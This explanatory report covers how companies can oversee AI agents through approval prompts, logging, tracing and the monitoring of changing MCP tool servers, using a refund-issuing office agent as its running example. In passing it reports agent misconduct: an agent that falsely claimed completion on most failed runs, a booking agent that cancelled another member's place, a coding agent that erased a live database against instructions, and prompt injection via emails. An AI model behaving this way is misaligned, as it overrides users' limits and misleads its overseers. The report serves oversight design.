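A permission should expire, and users should be able to withdraw it before then. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and found that only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. They also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In one of them, Claude Cowork, they found no way within the app to withdraw access to a folder, and an old session still had its access when they reopened it.

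An approval setting doesn't guarantee a prompt, either. With a tool set to "Needs approval", the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking and logged the call as requiring no approval. A draft does little harm, and the products may have changed since. Still, the lamp company should test whether its approval setting prompts a person before relying on it.

Letting the approver edit an action's arguments avoids a round of refusal and retry. After an edit, the software has to check the new values against the same limits, compute a new fingerprint and tell the agent about the change. Without that notice, the agent might refund 24 euros but write to Maria Keller that 48 are on the way.

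Vague plans are riskier to approve. UT Austin teaches that an approval should cover an exact effect and never a goal, because an agent with a goal such as "resolve the complaint" chooses the amount and the recipient later. The office agent can avoid this by doing its lookups first, then presenting the exact refund and reply calls together for a single decision by the employee. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. The employee can safely assume this about the two calls if the software binds the approval to them.

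When an agent asks for confirmation also affects how long a job takes. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirmation at intermediate points cut completion time by 13.54% compared with confirmation at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. Confirmation at the end would also come too late to prevent a refund.

### The test with 1,053 testers

A sound procedure still depends on the person reading the prompt. In August 2026, Anthropic published a controlled study of how well people review such prompts. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding task in a specially prepared environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage, because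 only the text of the prompt had changed.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the remaining cells:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
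| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

In this setting, a company that also had a person check every command auto mode allowed would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than with auto mode alone. The testers caught 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked, so the commands that were hard for the model to catch seem to have been hard for people too.

Early in a session, testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they caught about 5%, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different testers. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start, which could explain part of the decline.

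The study has other limits. The code did not belong to the testers and nothing of theirs was at risk, so developers protecting their own databases might read more carefully. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it reported the results in an article announcing that the product would become the default. The article doesn't give the number of harmless commands that testers or auto mode refused in the study, and a reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100%.

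The 13.6% points to a possible problem in office work but doesn't reliably estimate its size there, because refunds are easier to judge than shell commands. The decline over a session is more likely to apply to office work, because it depends less on what the prompt contains.

### Habituation to warnings

Researchers had found similar declines long before AI agents. They call the effect habituation, a weaker response to something a person has seen repeatedly. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues used brain scans and found a dramatic drop in visual processing after people had seen a warning only twice.

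Vance, Jenkins and colleagues followed people for longer in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*. Participants' attention to warnings declined over a five-day working week, although it partly recovered overnight. In a separate three-week field experiment, people installing apps on their phones became substantially less likely to heed permission warnings. The decline was much slower when the warnings kept changing their appearance, for instance with a red background, a symbol or a small movement.

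The same article summarises an earlier experiment similar to Anthropic's. Researchers showed people a dialog many times in quick succession and then changed its contents, and only 14% noticed immediately. In a follow-up, showing the dialog more often cut the share who noticed to a third.

The lamp company could therefore use different approval screens for a 900-euro refund and a 25-euro one, but showing fewer prompts would probably help more than redesigning them. The phone users in the field experiment saw warnings only when they installed apps, and they still became habituated to them. An employee supervising an agent may see dozens of prompts in a day.

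### What approval rates can and cannot show

In ordinary use of Claude Code, people approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex.

The 97% approval rate alone is weak evidence for that, because if one prompt in a thousand were dangerous, a perfectly careful person would approve 99.9% of prompts. The experiment with planted commands is much better evidence, since the right answer there was always to refuse.

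The plan figure shows that users don't accept everything Claude proposes, but people reject plans for many reasons unrelated to danger. A safe plan may solve the wrong problem or take an approach the user dislikes, and it is easy to change because the work hasn't started. Some users also ask for a plan because they intend to review it. The contrast therefore doesn't establish that people catch dangerous actions more often in plans. Anthropic could test this by planting a dangerous step in a plan, as it did with single commands.

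According to Anthropic, 62% of users have switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of damage to users' files and found that problems with user review had contributed to the damage in 105. In 80 cases, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files.

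### Experiments closer to office work

People without a software background did considerably better in an experiment on everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 of them supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these and took about eight seconds per decision.

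Approval rates varied widely between actions. Of the 34 people in that group, 30 approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 7 approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling. The prompts described each action in plain language, with the data, recipient or amount involved. More than a third of the actions were unwanted, so participants often had reason to say no. Unwanted actions are much rarer in real work. The plain-language prompts and the high share of unwanted actions probably both help to explain the gap between 59.6% and 13.6%.

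A second group first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. For each category they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions, mostly because they approved the others when asked. Yan could not establish why this group approved more, but the result shows that an "ask" rule only postpones the decision, so how well it protects the company depends on the person who later answers.

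All the groups felt highly in control, including the one that blocked the least, so the lamp company can't judge its approvals by asking staff whether they feel in control. Yan's participants risked no real money, and 18 actions are too few to test the effects of fatigue.

People who watch an agent continuously can still miss what it does. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people supervising agents on websites designed to manipulate users, for example with hidden terms. Supervision made people less likely to fall for the tricks in 14 of 16 tasks, often because they stopped the agent when it did something unexpected. But eight participants said they switched between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and often missed actions as the screen changed. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who read a detailed list of an agent's steps missed small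 errors with large consequences. A longer record therefore can't replace a short, computed statement of an action's effect.

### Interruption and clarification

As people gain experience with Claude Code, they individually approve fewer actions and interrupt it more often while it works. Anthropic found that new users approve all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rises to over 40% by their 750th session. The share of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) that users interrupt rises from 5% to around 9%.

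Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving each step to monitoring and intervening. That is plausible, but experienced users may also take on harder tasks, and people who disliked the product may have left before their 750th session. Many interruptions have little to do with safety. In 32% of all interruptions the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

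Interruption works less well for an office agent than for a coding agent, because a refund may go through before anyone can stop it. The company can hold outgoing emails for two minutes to give people time to intervene. Yan similarly suggests a countdown during which the user can cancel a reversible action.

The agent can also stop by itself. Anthropic found that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it also asks more often than people interrupt it. It stops most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It also stops to clarify a vague request (13%) or to seek approval before an action (11%). A question such as "Which Maria Keller do you mean?" is useful because it reaches the employee before the agent has prepared a plausible refund for the wrong customer.

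But an agent asks only if it recognises that something is unclear. *CURA* (2026) found that an agent operating a desktop computer claimed the task was complete in 64 of its 71 failed runs and declared failure in none. Anthropic also cautions that Claude may not stop at the right moments. The company using the agent can encourage it to ask questions, but shouldn't assume the refund is correct because the agent didn't ask any.

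### Is approval of each action a formality?

*Approval is not oversight* (2026), an opinion piece by Unless, a company that sells customer-service agents, calls the permission prompt "a queue people learn to clear". It argues that someone should decide in advance what an agent may do and software should enforce that decision. Holloran adds that a prompt nobody reads can be worse than none, because it leaves a record that a person signed off.

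*Unless* supports its case with an incident at an Australian gym. A user asked an agent to book a class, and the agent discovered that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation. It cancelled the place of the person at the top of the waiting list and moved its user up. *Unless* argues that a permission prompt would not have helped, because the action looked like what the user wanted. That is true of a prompt such as "Book the class?", but a prompt that showed the actual call, "Cancel another member's place", would probably have alerted the user. The incident is therefore stronger evidence against vague prompts than against approval.

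Anthropic opposes rules that would require a person to approve every action, arguing that they create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It wants people to be able to monitor an agent and intervene. Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that work without interruption, though its own experiment supports the argument.

Others want an identified person to approve consequential actions. Auth0's *Secure “Human in the Loop” Interactions for AI Agents* argues that an agent should pause and get a person's confirmation for high-stakes actions, even if the person answers later from another device. Auth0 sells identity software, so it too has a commercial interest. UT Austin's lecture calls for a person to approve each exact email, grade and software release, and for two people to approve the deletion of data. It cites a July 2025 incident in which a coding agent on the platform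 Replit ran a command nobody had seen and erased a live database, despite repeated instructions to change nothing.

The two sides are closer than they sound. Anthropic still wants people to check high-stakes production changes, and Unless wants a person to approve the limits on irreversible actions. They mostly disagree about whether a person should also judge the individual action once the limits are in place. I think someone at the lamp company should do so for a small number of actions, because an employee who has read the email can establish which Maria Keller wrote the complaint, which a limit of 100 euros can't do. The company can also ask a named approver about the decision afterwards, and Mitchell and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act legally requires effective human oversight.

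### Which of the lamp company's actions need a person

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) argues that payments, deletions, permission changes and outgoing messages don't all need the same oversight, but that a company should explicitly assign each of them some form of it. The lamp company might do so like this:

| Action | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Look up a customer or read a complaint | A rule allows it |
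| Refund up to 20 euros on an order the employee has named | A rule allows it, up to a daily total |
| Refund between 20 and 100 euros, such as Maria Keller's | An employee who may issue refunds herself |
| Refund above 100 euros | The agent cannot make it; a manager does so by hand |
| Reply to the address in the customer's record | A reviewer model, or the employee along with the refund |
| Email to an unknown address or to every customer | An employee, who sees the recipients and attachments |
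| Export or delete customer records | Two people |

This is looser than the UT Austin scheme, which would require a person to approve every email. The lamp company's agent writes replies all day, and approving each one would use up the attention the reviewer needs for unusual cases.

At the rates assumed earlier, the company would have about 50 calls a day to approve. If these came in pairs of a refund and its reply, showing each pair in one prompt would leave 25 decisions. If several employees shared those decisions, each would see far fewer than the 50 prompts after which Anthropic's testers caught so little.

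The company can also measure whether its approvals work. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors to see whether the reviewer catches them. Once a week, the software could present a refund for an order that the customer never placed, using a test account so that a mistaken approval moves no money. Another warning sign is that review times fall while approval rates stay constant. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such checks are a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the results in performance reviews. They propose responding to a missed error with a break, a change of task or more training. They would also remove productivity targets that discourage careful review, since an employee who must clear a set number of complaints an hour has a reason to approve Maria Keller's refund without opening her email.

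## Logging actions across many services

After the employee approves Maria Keller's refund, the host application, the gateway and the payments service may each keep a record of it. Jin and colleagues list repudiation as a threat to an agent runtime, which they define as being unable to tell which call or decision caused a failure. The lamp company may need to find that cause months later, when the employee has forgotten the case and the model, the rules and the tool have all changed.

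### The record of one refund

A full record of the refund might look like this, with invented identifiers:

```json
{
  "task_id": "task_5c1e",
  "trace_id": "7d1f...",
  "call_id": "call_7f3a",
  "parent_call_id": null,
  "user": "j.brandt",
  "instruction_id": "msg_2207",
  "agent": "office-agent 3.2",
  "model": "example-model-2026-10-01",
  "tool_server": "payments 1.8.0",
  "tool": "create_refund",
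  "tool_definition": "sha256:9c4d...",
  "arguments": {"order_id": "88317", "amount": 48.00, "currency": "EUR"},
  "read_untrusted_text": true,
  "decision": {
    "outcome": "ask",
    "decided_by": "rule: ask create_refund",
    "rules_version": "2026-11-30"
  },
  "approval": {
    "approver": "j.brandt",
    "approved_at": "2026-12-04T10:00:00+01:00",
    "digest": "b21..."
  },
  "sent_at": "2026-12-04T10:00:05+01:00",
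  "result": {
    "status": "succeeded",
    "refund_id": "re_60317",
    "received_at": "2026-12-04T10:00:07+01:00"
  }
}
```

The instruction identifier links to the employee's exact words, so a reader can compare the refund with the request. The tool-definition fingerprint identifies the description and arguments that the model had when it chose the tool. The rules version matters because a rule that requires approval for a call today may have allowed it automatically last month. If a reviewer model had made the decision, the record would need that model's version, its policy and its verdict.

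*The Ticket That Tells the Agent What to Do* (Stevens, 2026) presents a worked design for a support agent. The design computes each approval's digest from the employee, the task, the support ticket and the exact arguments, so nobody can reuse an approval on another ticket. It also keeps a flag for whether the session has read untrusted content. Every tool result counts as untrusted, even one from the company's own database, because a customer may have typed the text in one of its columns.

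The software should record each call in two steps, once before sending it and again after the reply. If the connection fails in between, the log will contain, for example, a refund request with no result, and somebody can check with the payments service before the agent tries again. The software should also log refused calls, since a run of refusals may be the first sign of an attack.

### Following one call between programs

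No single program has the whole story of the refund:

| Record | What it holds | Its own identifier |
|---|---|---|
| Host application | The instruction, the conversation, the proposed call and the approval | `call_7f3a` |
| Gateway | The tool, the arguments, the gateway's decision and the reply | A request number |
| Payments service | The account, the order, the amount and the movement of money | `re_60317` |

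Distributed tracing joins such records. The host creates a random trace ID when the task begins, and each program that handles the request stores this ID and passes it on. Each step, called a span, also has an ID of its own and names the step that caused it. In MCP, the IDs travel in a metadata field of the call:

```json
"_meta": {
  "traceparent": "00-7d1f6a0c93e84b52a1c0de4477b9f318-51ac09e2b7d4f603-01"
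}
```

The longest part is the trace ID, and the next part identifies the calling step. PPC Land explains that when every program supports tracing, one tree of steps covers the host, the tool server and whatever the server calls downstream.

MCP's July release standardized the names of the three tracing keys, `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage`, so that traces match across developer kits (Model Context Protocol (2026)). In a proposal for a related protocol, Cole gives the example of a trace that breaks because one program writes `traceparent` while the other looks for `otel.traceparent`.

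MCP specifies how to write the keys but doesn't require programs to send them. Clients and servers produce separate traces by default, according to Langfuse, which makes tracing software. Support also varies by programming language. Version 2 of the Python package for MCP passes the trace on automatically (Strands Agents), whereas the Ruby kit delivers the keys unchanged and leaves developers to connect them to a tracing system (Model Context Protocol's *Server Context*).

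The same release removed another way of grouping calls. Vaswani (2026) explains in *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28* that a server could assign a session ID under the previous revision. The current revision has no protocol-level sessions. If a server needs to remember something between calls, it issues a handle, which the agent passes back as an ordinary argument (Model Context Protocol). A company that used session IDs to group its logs now has to create its own task IDs. MCP's logging feature, which let servers send log messages to clients, is also being phased out, though it will work for at least twelve months after the release. The Agentic AI Foundation suggests OpenTelemetry as one replacement.

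OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for traces, logs and measurements. Its conventions for generative AI set standard names for things such as the model, the tool and the agent's steps, so that one search works across products. According to a version history by the database company Greptime (2026), version 1.38 added details of tool calls and version 1.39 added coverage of MCP. The project moved the conventions to their own repository in June 2026. Wang (2026) reported in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that they still had "Development" status and no official release on 21 August. Field names may still change, so the lamp company should note which version its software follows.

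An OpenTelemetry trace may also omit the most important details of the refund, the amount and the order. A proposal on GitHub for the project's shared MCP code makes recording tool arguments opt-in. This default protects customers' data, but it would leave those details out of the record of the agent's `create_refund` call.

### Why records fail to match

The most common obstacle is probably the lack of a shared identifier. Even Anthropic has "no reliable way" to group independent requests to its API into sessions of agent activity. It can do so in Claude Code because it controls that host. The lamp company can create a task ID in its own host, but an outside payments service may not store it. If it doesn't, the company should save the service's refund number in its own log and put its call ID in any reference field the service offers.

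Shared accounts also make it harder to tell which agent took an action. If every agent in the company uses one payments credential, every refund appears in the service's log under the same account. The company can still trace a refund by matching its number to an entry in its own log, but if that entry is missing, it can't tell which agent issued the refund. Giving each agent a separate credential would narrow the search.

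Differences between services' clocks can make events appear in the wrong order. Suppose the refund is approved at 10:00:00 and the payments service executes it at 10:00:06, but the service's clock is 90 seconds slow. Its log records the refund at 09:58:36, before the approval, so an investigator might conclude that the agent acted without permission. Synchronising the clocks reduces such errors, but the links between spans are better evidence of order because they don't depend on any clock.

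Even within the company's own software, the log can lose the link between a request and the resulting action when a subagent does the work. If the office agent delegates the refund to a subagent that starts a new trace, the log doesn't show which employee requested it. The host has to pass the task ID and the employee's identity to the subagent, and record the delegating call as the parent of the subagent's actions. The host's code must do this, because a model that writes its own identifiers can get them wrong or copy them from text planted by an attacker.

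### What a hash chain can reveal

An employee who issued a fraudulent refund might edit the log afterwards. A hash-chained log makes this detectable by computing each entry's fingerprint from both its contents and the previous fingerprint. A toy version shows the principle. Multiply the previous fingerprint by 7, add the refund in euros, and keep the last two digits:

| Entry | Refund | Calculation | Fingerprint |
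|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 euros | 7 × 0 + 48 = 48 | 48 |
| 2 | 15 euros | 7 × 48 + 15 = 351 | 51 |
| 3 | 20 euros | 7 × 51 + 20 = 377 | 77 |

If someone changes the second refund to 5 euros, its fingerprint should be 41, which doesn't match the stored 51. If they also replace the 51 with 41, the third fingerprint should be 07 instead of 77. To hide the change, they would have to recompute every later fingerprint, and the chain would then end in a different number. An accountant who received the number 77 that evening could prove that somebody had altered the log.

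The toy function is easy to cheat because a refund of 115 euros also gives 51. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint.

A chain of log entries linked by fingerprints exposes edits, insertions, reordering and deletions in the middle. Removing the newest entries leaves a shorter chain that is still valid, so the company also needs an outside copy of the latest fingerprint. Without that copy, anyone who can rewrite the whole log can replace it with a new, consistent history, though they also need the signing key if the entries are signed.

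In *SchemaCaps*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) built a program that sits between the agent and the tool server and adds a signed, chained receipt for each decision. Its check detects whether the local log has been tampered with or truncated, but not equivocation, in which someone shows different versions of the log to different parties. They note that detecting equivocation would require a transparency log, a shared record that lets outsiders compare the versions they received.

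Chaining also cannot ensure that entries are accurate or that the log is complete. If the host records the wrong approver, the chain preserves the error, and a refund that bypasses the gateway never enters the gateway's log. A fingerprint does not prove when it was made. Ameur and colleagues hashed their research plan at 15:25 UTC on 29 September 2026, before collecting their data, but did not deposit it with a third party, so they describe the order of events as self-attested.

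### Review after the fact

The lamp company's rules let about 450 refunds and replies a day go through without a person's approval. Checking a random 45 of them, at 20 seconds each, would take 15 minutes a day. If one of the 450 is wrong, the sample has a 10% chance of including it. If one is wrong every day, daily checks have about an 88% chance of finding at least one in 20 working days, provided the checker recognises the error. Random sampling is therefore better for finding a recurring fault than a single theft.

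Alerts are better for rare events. The company can set one for an unusual number of refunds in an hour, or for several refunds just below the 20-euro limit. It should also compare the payments service's list of refunds with its own gateway log every day. A refund that appears only in the service's list bypassed the gateway, perhaps through a browser or a shell command, so no alert on the gateway's log could have detected it.

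An AI model can review logs before people do. OpenAI (2026) described how its security team does this when monitoring employees' use of Codex. Ordinary security software records that a process started, a file changed or a program attempted a connection, but gives little indication of why. Codex can also export logs of the user's prompts, approval decisions, tool results, use of MCP servers, and network requests that the sandbox allowed or denied. When security software on an employee's computer raises an alert, an AI triage agent reads these logs and compares the activity with the user's original request. The security team then uses the agent's analysis to decide whether the event was expected behaviour, a harmless mistake or something to escalate.

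OpenAI gives no figures for how many alerts the triage agent handles or how often it is wrong. The method also fits coding better than office work, because a wrong refund may never trigger an alert on the employee's computer. The lamp company would therefore have to start the triage from its daily comparison or a customer's complaint. Its triage model would also read the stranger's email that may have misled the agent, so the model should not be able to close a case or change anything.

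Anthropic also reviewed actions after the fact, in a study of nearly a million API calls, and found some alarming activity by grouping similar calls. The riskiest group of calls planted backdoors, disguised as ordinary features, to steal access keys. Anthropic believes that many such calls were security tests. It could not tell whether the financial trades that Claude ordered took place. To protect privacy, Anthropic dropped groups with too few calls or customers, so the study can describe general patterns but would miss a harmful action that only one customer's agent took.

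### Reconstructing and reversing a mistake

Suppose the Maria Keller who was owed the refund writes three days later that it never came. The investigator uses the refund number to find the call in the log, then uses the task ID to find the steps before it. If the customer lookup returned two people and the agent chose the first, the agent made the mistake. If the lookup returned only the wrong person, the fault is in the database or the search. The investigator also checks what the approval screen showed, because an employee who saw only "Refund 48 euros" could not have noticed the error.

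Asking the agent why it chose that customer is less useful, because the model would produce a new explanation that may be unrelated to the original choice. Rerunning the task can help, as long as the software supplies the recorded results instead of calling the services again.

The next step is to look for other cases. A search for the same rule version, tool definition or sender may find more refunds with the same fault. How much the company can reverse depends partly on what it logged:

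| Action | What the company can do | What the log must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Change to a customer record | Restore the old value | The value before the change |
| Refund to the wrong person | Ask for the money back, and pay the right person | The refund number and the recipient |
| Email to the wrong person | Send a correction and, for personal data, assess whether to report a breach | The recipients and a way to find the exact text |

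Each correction is also an action that can go wrong. For example, restoring last week's address would erase any change the customer made yesterday, so the software should first check that the current value is still the one the agent wrote.

### Secrets and personal data in the log

The log combines data from five services, which makes it more attractive to a thief than some of the services are. A tool call's arguments may contain a password or an access key, and the body of an email may contain a customer's medical reason for a complaint. OpenAI's published Codex configuration turns on logging of users' prompts, which often contain such details.

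The safest time to remove a secret is before the software writes the log entry, because copies spread quickly to backups and search tools. Pattern-matching scanners can find a typical access key but miss secrets in unusual forms. For narrow tools, the company can instead list the fields to keep. The refund log needs the order, amount and currency. The email log can keep the recipients, the names and sizes of attachments, and a pointer to the copy in the mail system.

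Redaction also removes evidence. If the log omits attachments, nobody can establish that the agent sent `customers.csv` to a stranger. Replacing a value with its fingerprint partly solves this, since an investigator can later check whether a particular file matches. But someone can work out a short value, such as a phone number, by computing the fingerprint of every possibility, so the company should compute fingerprints with a secret key.

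Tracing can also leak data in a less obvious way. The Model Context Protocol warns that trace data may include identifiers that link records together. The `baggage` key can carry almost any text to every service along the way, so it is a bad place to put a customer's name.

The company can limit which records each person can read. A manager who counts refused calls doesn't need to read the emails, and the company could give an investigator access to one task at a time and record each use. Such limits also make review harder, as they did in Anthropic's study. Some products collect far more. In August 2026, Anthropic added an interface that gives business customers full transcripts of Claude Code sessions on their developers' machines. Hyrax's *Anthropic's Compliance API Logs Claude Code Sessions, Half a Story* (2026) points out that a company cannot tell from these logs whether anyone properly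 granted the agent its access. A company needs a separate register of permissions for that.

Retention limits conflict with hash chains because deleting a customer's data from an old entry breaks the chain. The usual solution is to chain only keyed hashes of the entries, using a separate key for each, and store the contents elsewhere. A company can then delete an entry's contents and key without breaking the chain. It might keep email text for 30 days and the bare record of each refund for much longer.

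### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act's duties on logging and human oversight apply only to high-risk systems, and none of them applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them:

| High-risk system | Duties start |
|---|---|
| Systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act | 2 December 2027 |
| Products, or their safety components, under the EU product laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

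Sensitive uses include analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications (Euronews, 2025). A system on the market before its compliance date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

The amendment did not change the wording of the four main articles. Two of them cover how the provider, the company that develops a system or has it developed, must build that system. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These events must help people identify risks and monitor the system, but the article lists required fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. It does not require a record as detailed as the one for Maria Keller's refund.

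The European Commission's *Article 14* requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to their own tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it safely. The article doesn't require a person to approve every action, and it requires confirmation by two people only for remote biometric identification, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement.

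Providers must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise (Springlex's *Article 19 Automatically generated logs* (2024)). The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Deployers must also monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Employers must tell affected workers before using such a system at work. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, recommends evidence of oversight such as a named reviewer, the events that trigger intervention, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. It warns that an organisational chart won't prove that anyone does this oversight.

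The limit to logs "under their control" matters for agents with many outside tools because other companies hold much of the evidence. The amended Act requires a provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with suppliers of its tools and services, covering the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. It exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools, an exemption that would cover many public MCP servers. For products under Annex I, the European Commission may limit some duties, including those on logging and oversight design, where product law already gives equal protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases.

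An agent that answers complaints about lamps and issues refunds is probably not high-risk, so these articles would not apply to it. Data-protection law applies to its logs either way. If the lamp company also had the agent rank job applicants from their CVs, that use would probably fall under the Act from December 2027, and the company would have to keep the logs of that use for at least six months.

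## When outside tools change after they were approved

The lamp company based its refund rules on the description and arguments that the payments company had published for `create_refund`. The payments company can later change either of these, move the server to another address, or change what the tool does without updating its definition. Such changes are called interface drift.

| What changes | Example | Effect on the agent | Effect on oversight |
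|---|---|---|---|
| Description | The text now recommends refunding the whole order | The agent may choose a different tool or amount | Rules still match the tool's name, but whoever approved it read a different text |
| Arguments | A new optional argument, `payout_account`, redirects the money | None, unless the new argument is compulsory | A limit on the amount does not cover the new argument |
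| Destination | The payments server moves to another host | Usually none | The same name in the rules and the log now means a different machine |
| Behaviour, with an identical definition | Refunds become store credit | None, because the result is still "succeeded" | A comparison of definitions finds nothing |

Changes that break the agent are the easiest to notice. If the payments company renames `order_id`, refunds fail and somebody investigates. Changes that leave every old call working are worse for oversight because nobody has a reason to look. After the payments company adds `payout_account`, the agent keeps issuing refunds, but an attacker could now plant text in an email that gets it to fill in the new argument while the amount stays below 100 euros. The company using the agent might learn about the store credit only when Maria Keller complains.

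A host usually learns about a new tool list from the server itself. The Model Context Protocol lets a server notify clients that its list has changed. Since the July 2026 revision, the server also declares how long a client may treat the list as current, though the protocol's *Caching hints* lets clients decide whether to follow this. Neither mechanism requires anyone to approve the new list, and neither alerts the client when a server changes its behaviour but not its list.

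### How often registered servers change

The official MCP registry is a public directory where anyone can publish a server under a name that host applications look up at installation. In September 2026, Kraishan published *Same Name, Different Server*, a census of the registry's 21,643 servers. For the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, Kraishan could compare each version with the next.

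| Change between versions | Share of the 8,900 servers |
|---|---|
| Any change to the description, packages or remote address | 51.1% |
| At least one silent change | 40.6% |
| Rewritten description | 36.4% |
| Remote address moved to a different host | 4.2% |

A change is silent if a server's meaning or destination changes but its identifiers stay the same. Any rewritten description counts, so the 40.6% includes spelling corrections as well as new claims about what a server does.

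Of the 8,900 servers, 370 (4.2%) moved to a different host but kept their names. The protocol does not notify existing users that their calls now go elsewhere. Kraishan expects that most moves were routine migrations, but points out that neither the registry nor the host application can distinguish a migration from a takeover. The share is probably higher among remote services like the lamp company's, because many of the 8,900 servers run on the user's own computer and have no remote address that could change.

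These percentages exclude servers with only one version. With those included, about 21% of registered servers changed what they advertise. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) tracked the same registry for 89 days and found that 11.9% of entries changed within 30 days, counting new version numbers, and that 3.3% changed their description.

Changes were also unevenly spread across servers. On a typical day, 1.465% of entries changed. If those changes had been spread at random, 1 − (1 − 0.01465)³⁰, or 35.8%, of servers would have changed within a month. Bharti measured a third of that share, because the same servers changed repeatedly. Three quarters never changed during the study, and the 5% that changed most often produced 61% of all changes. New servers were the least stable. In a group that Bharti followed from the start, changes fell from 20.2 per 1,000 server-days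 in the first week to 6.9 in the tenth. The lamp company should therefore watch a newly published server more closely than one that has been stable for a year.

### Why the registry cannot show a changed tool

None of the registry's 72,606 version records contains a tool definition, because the registry's format has no field for one. A record describes the server as a whole in at most 100 characters and lists its packages and remote addresses. The payments company can therefore add `payout_account` to `create_refund` without changing its registry entry.

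Finding such changes requires running successive versions of a server and comparing their tool lists. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,273 versions of 515 servers and found that, by the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%. It also tested remotely hosted servers every week, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% over three months. Many outside tools therefore disappear altogether, which is easy to notice.

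Kraishan recommends that the registry keep versions of tool definitions and that a move to a new host require new consent from the user. Until then, a host application can itself store the approved host name and warn the user if that name changes.

### Silent changes and security findings

Kraishan also scanned the source code of 14,353 servers for eight kinds of weakness. Among the 6,699 with several versions and available code, servers with silent changes had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity finding. If the link is sound, companies could use silent changes as a warning sign, because anyone can see them in the registry without reading code.

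However, the scanner, which searches for patterns in the text of the code, is often wrong. Kraishan checked 294 of its findings by hand, and only 56% were real. That share ranged from 93% for dependencies without a fixed version to 17% for command injection, in which an outsider's input is run as a command. Most of the high-severity findings were about servers that accept network connections without authentication, and 71% of the findings of this type were real. Correcting for false alarms lowers the share of servers with a high-severity weakness from 11.1% to about 7.6%.

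False alarms would reduce the measured link between silent changes and weaknesses if they were equally common in both groups of servers, but increase it if servers that change often also have more code for the scanner to flag. Larger code bases did have considerably more findings, and the 2.96 figure is not adjusted for size. Kraishan does not claim that the changes cause the weaknesses and thinks careless development may cause both. A company can reasonably use frequent silent changes to decide which servers to inspect first, but not to decide which are unsafe.

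### What changed tools do to an agent's work

An agent can also perform worse after an update even if all its calls remain valid. Liu and colleagues used a language model to write 201 tasks for 123 MCP servers. They then had a second model update the servers' code with the kinds of changes they had seen in real releases, such as added tools or rewritten descriptions, and told it to keep existing functions working. A judge model scored the agents from 1 to 10 on how well they completed the tasks.

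| Model | Original servers | After five rounds of updates | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.24 | 13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.18 | 14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.77 | 5.3% |

The agents read the current definitions at the start of each task, so outdated information cannot explain the decline. Adding a tool lowered scores the most, by 0.96 points, compared with 0.81 for rewriting a tool's description and only 0.13 for removing a tool. In one task, an agent had to find train tickets from Beijing to Shanghai. With the original description, it could search by city and found all the trains. The new description recommended looking up station codes first, so the agent searched for trains between just two stations and missed the rest.

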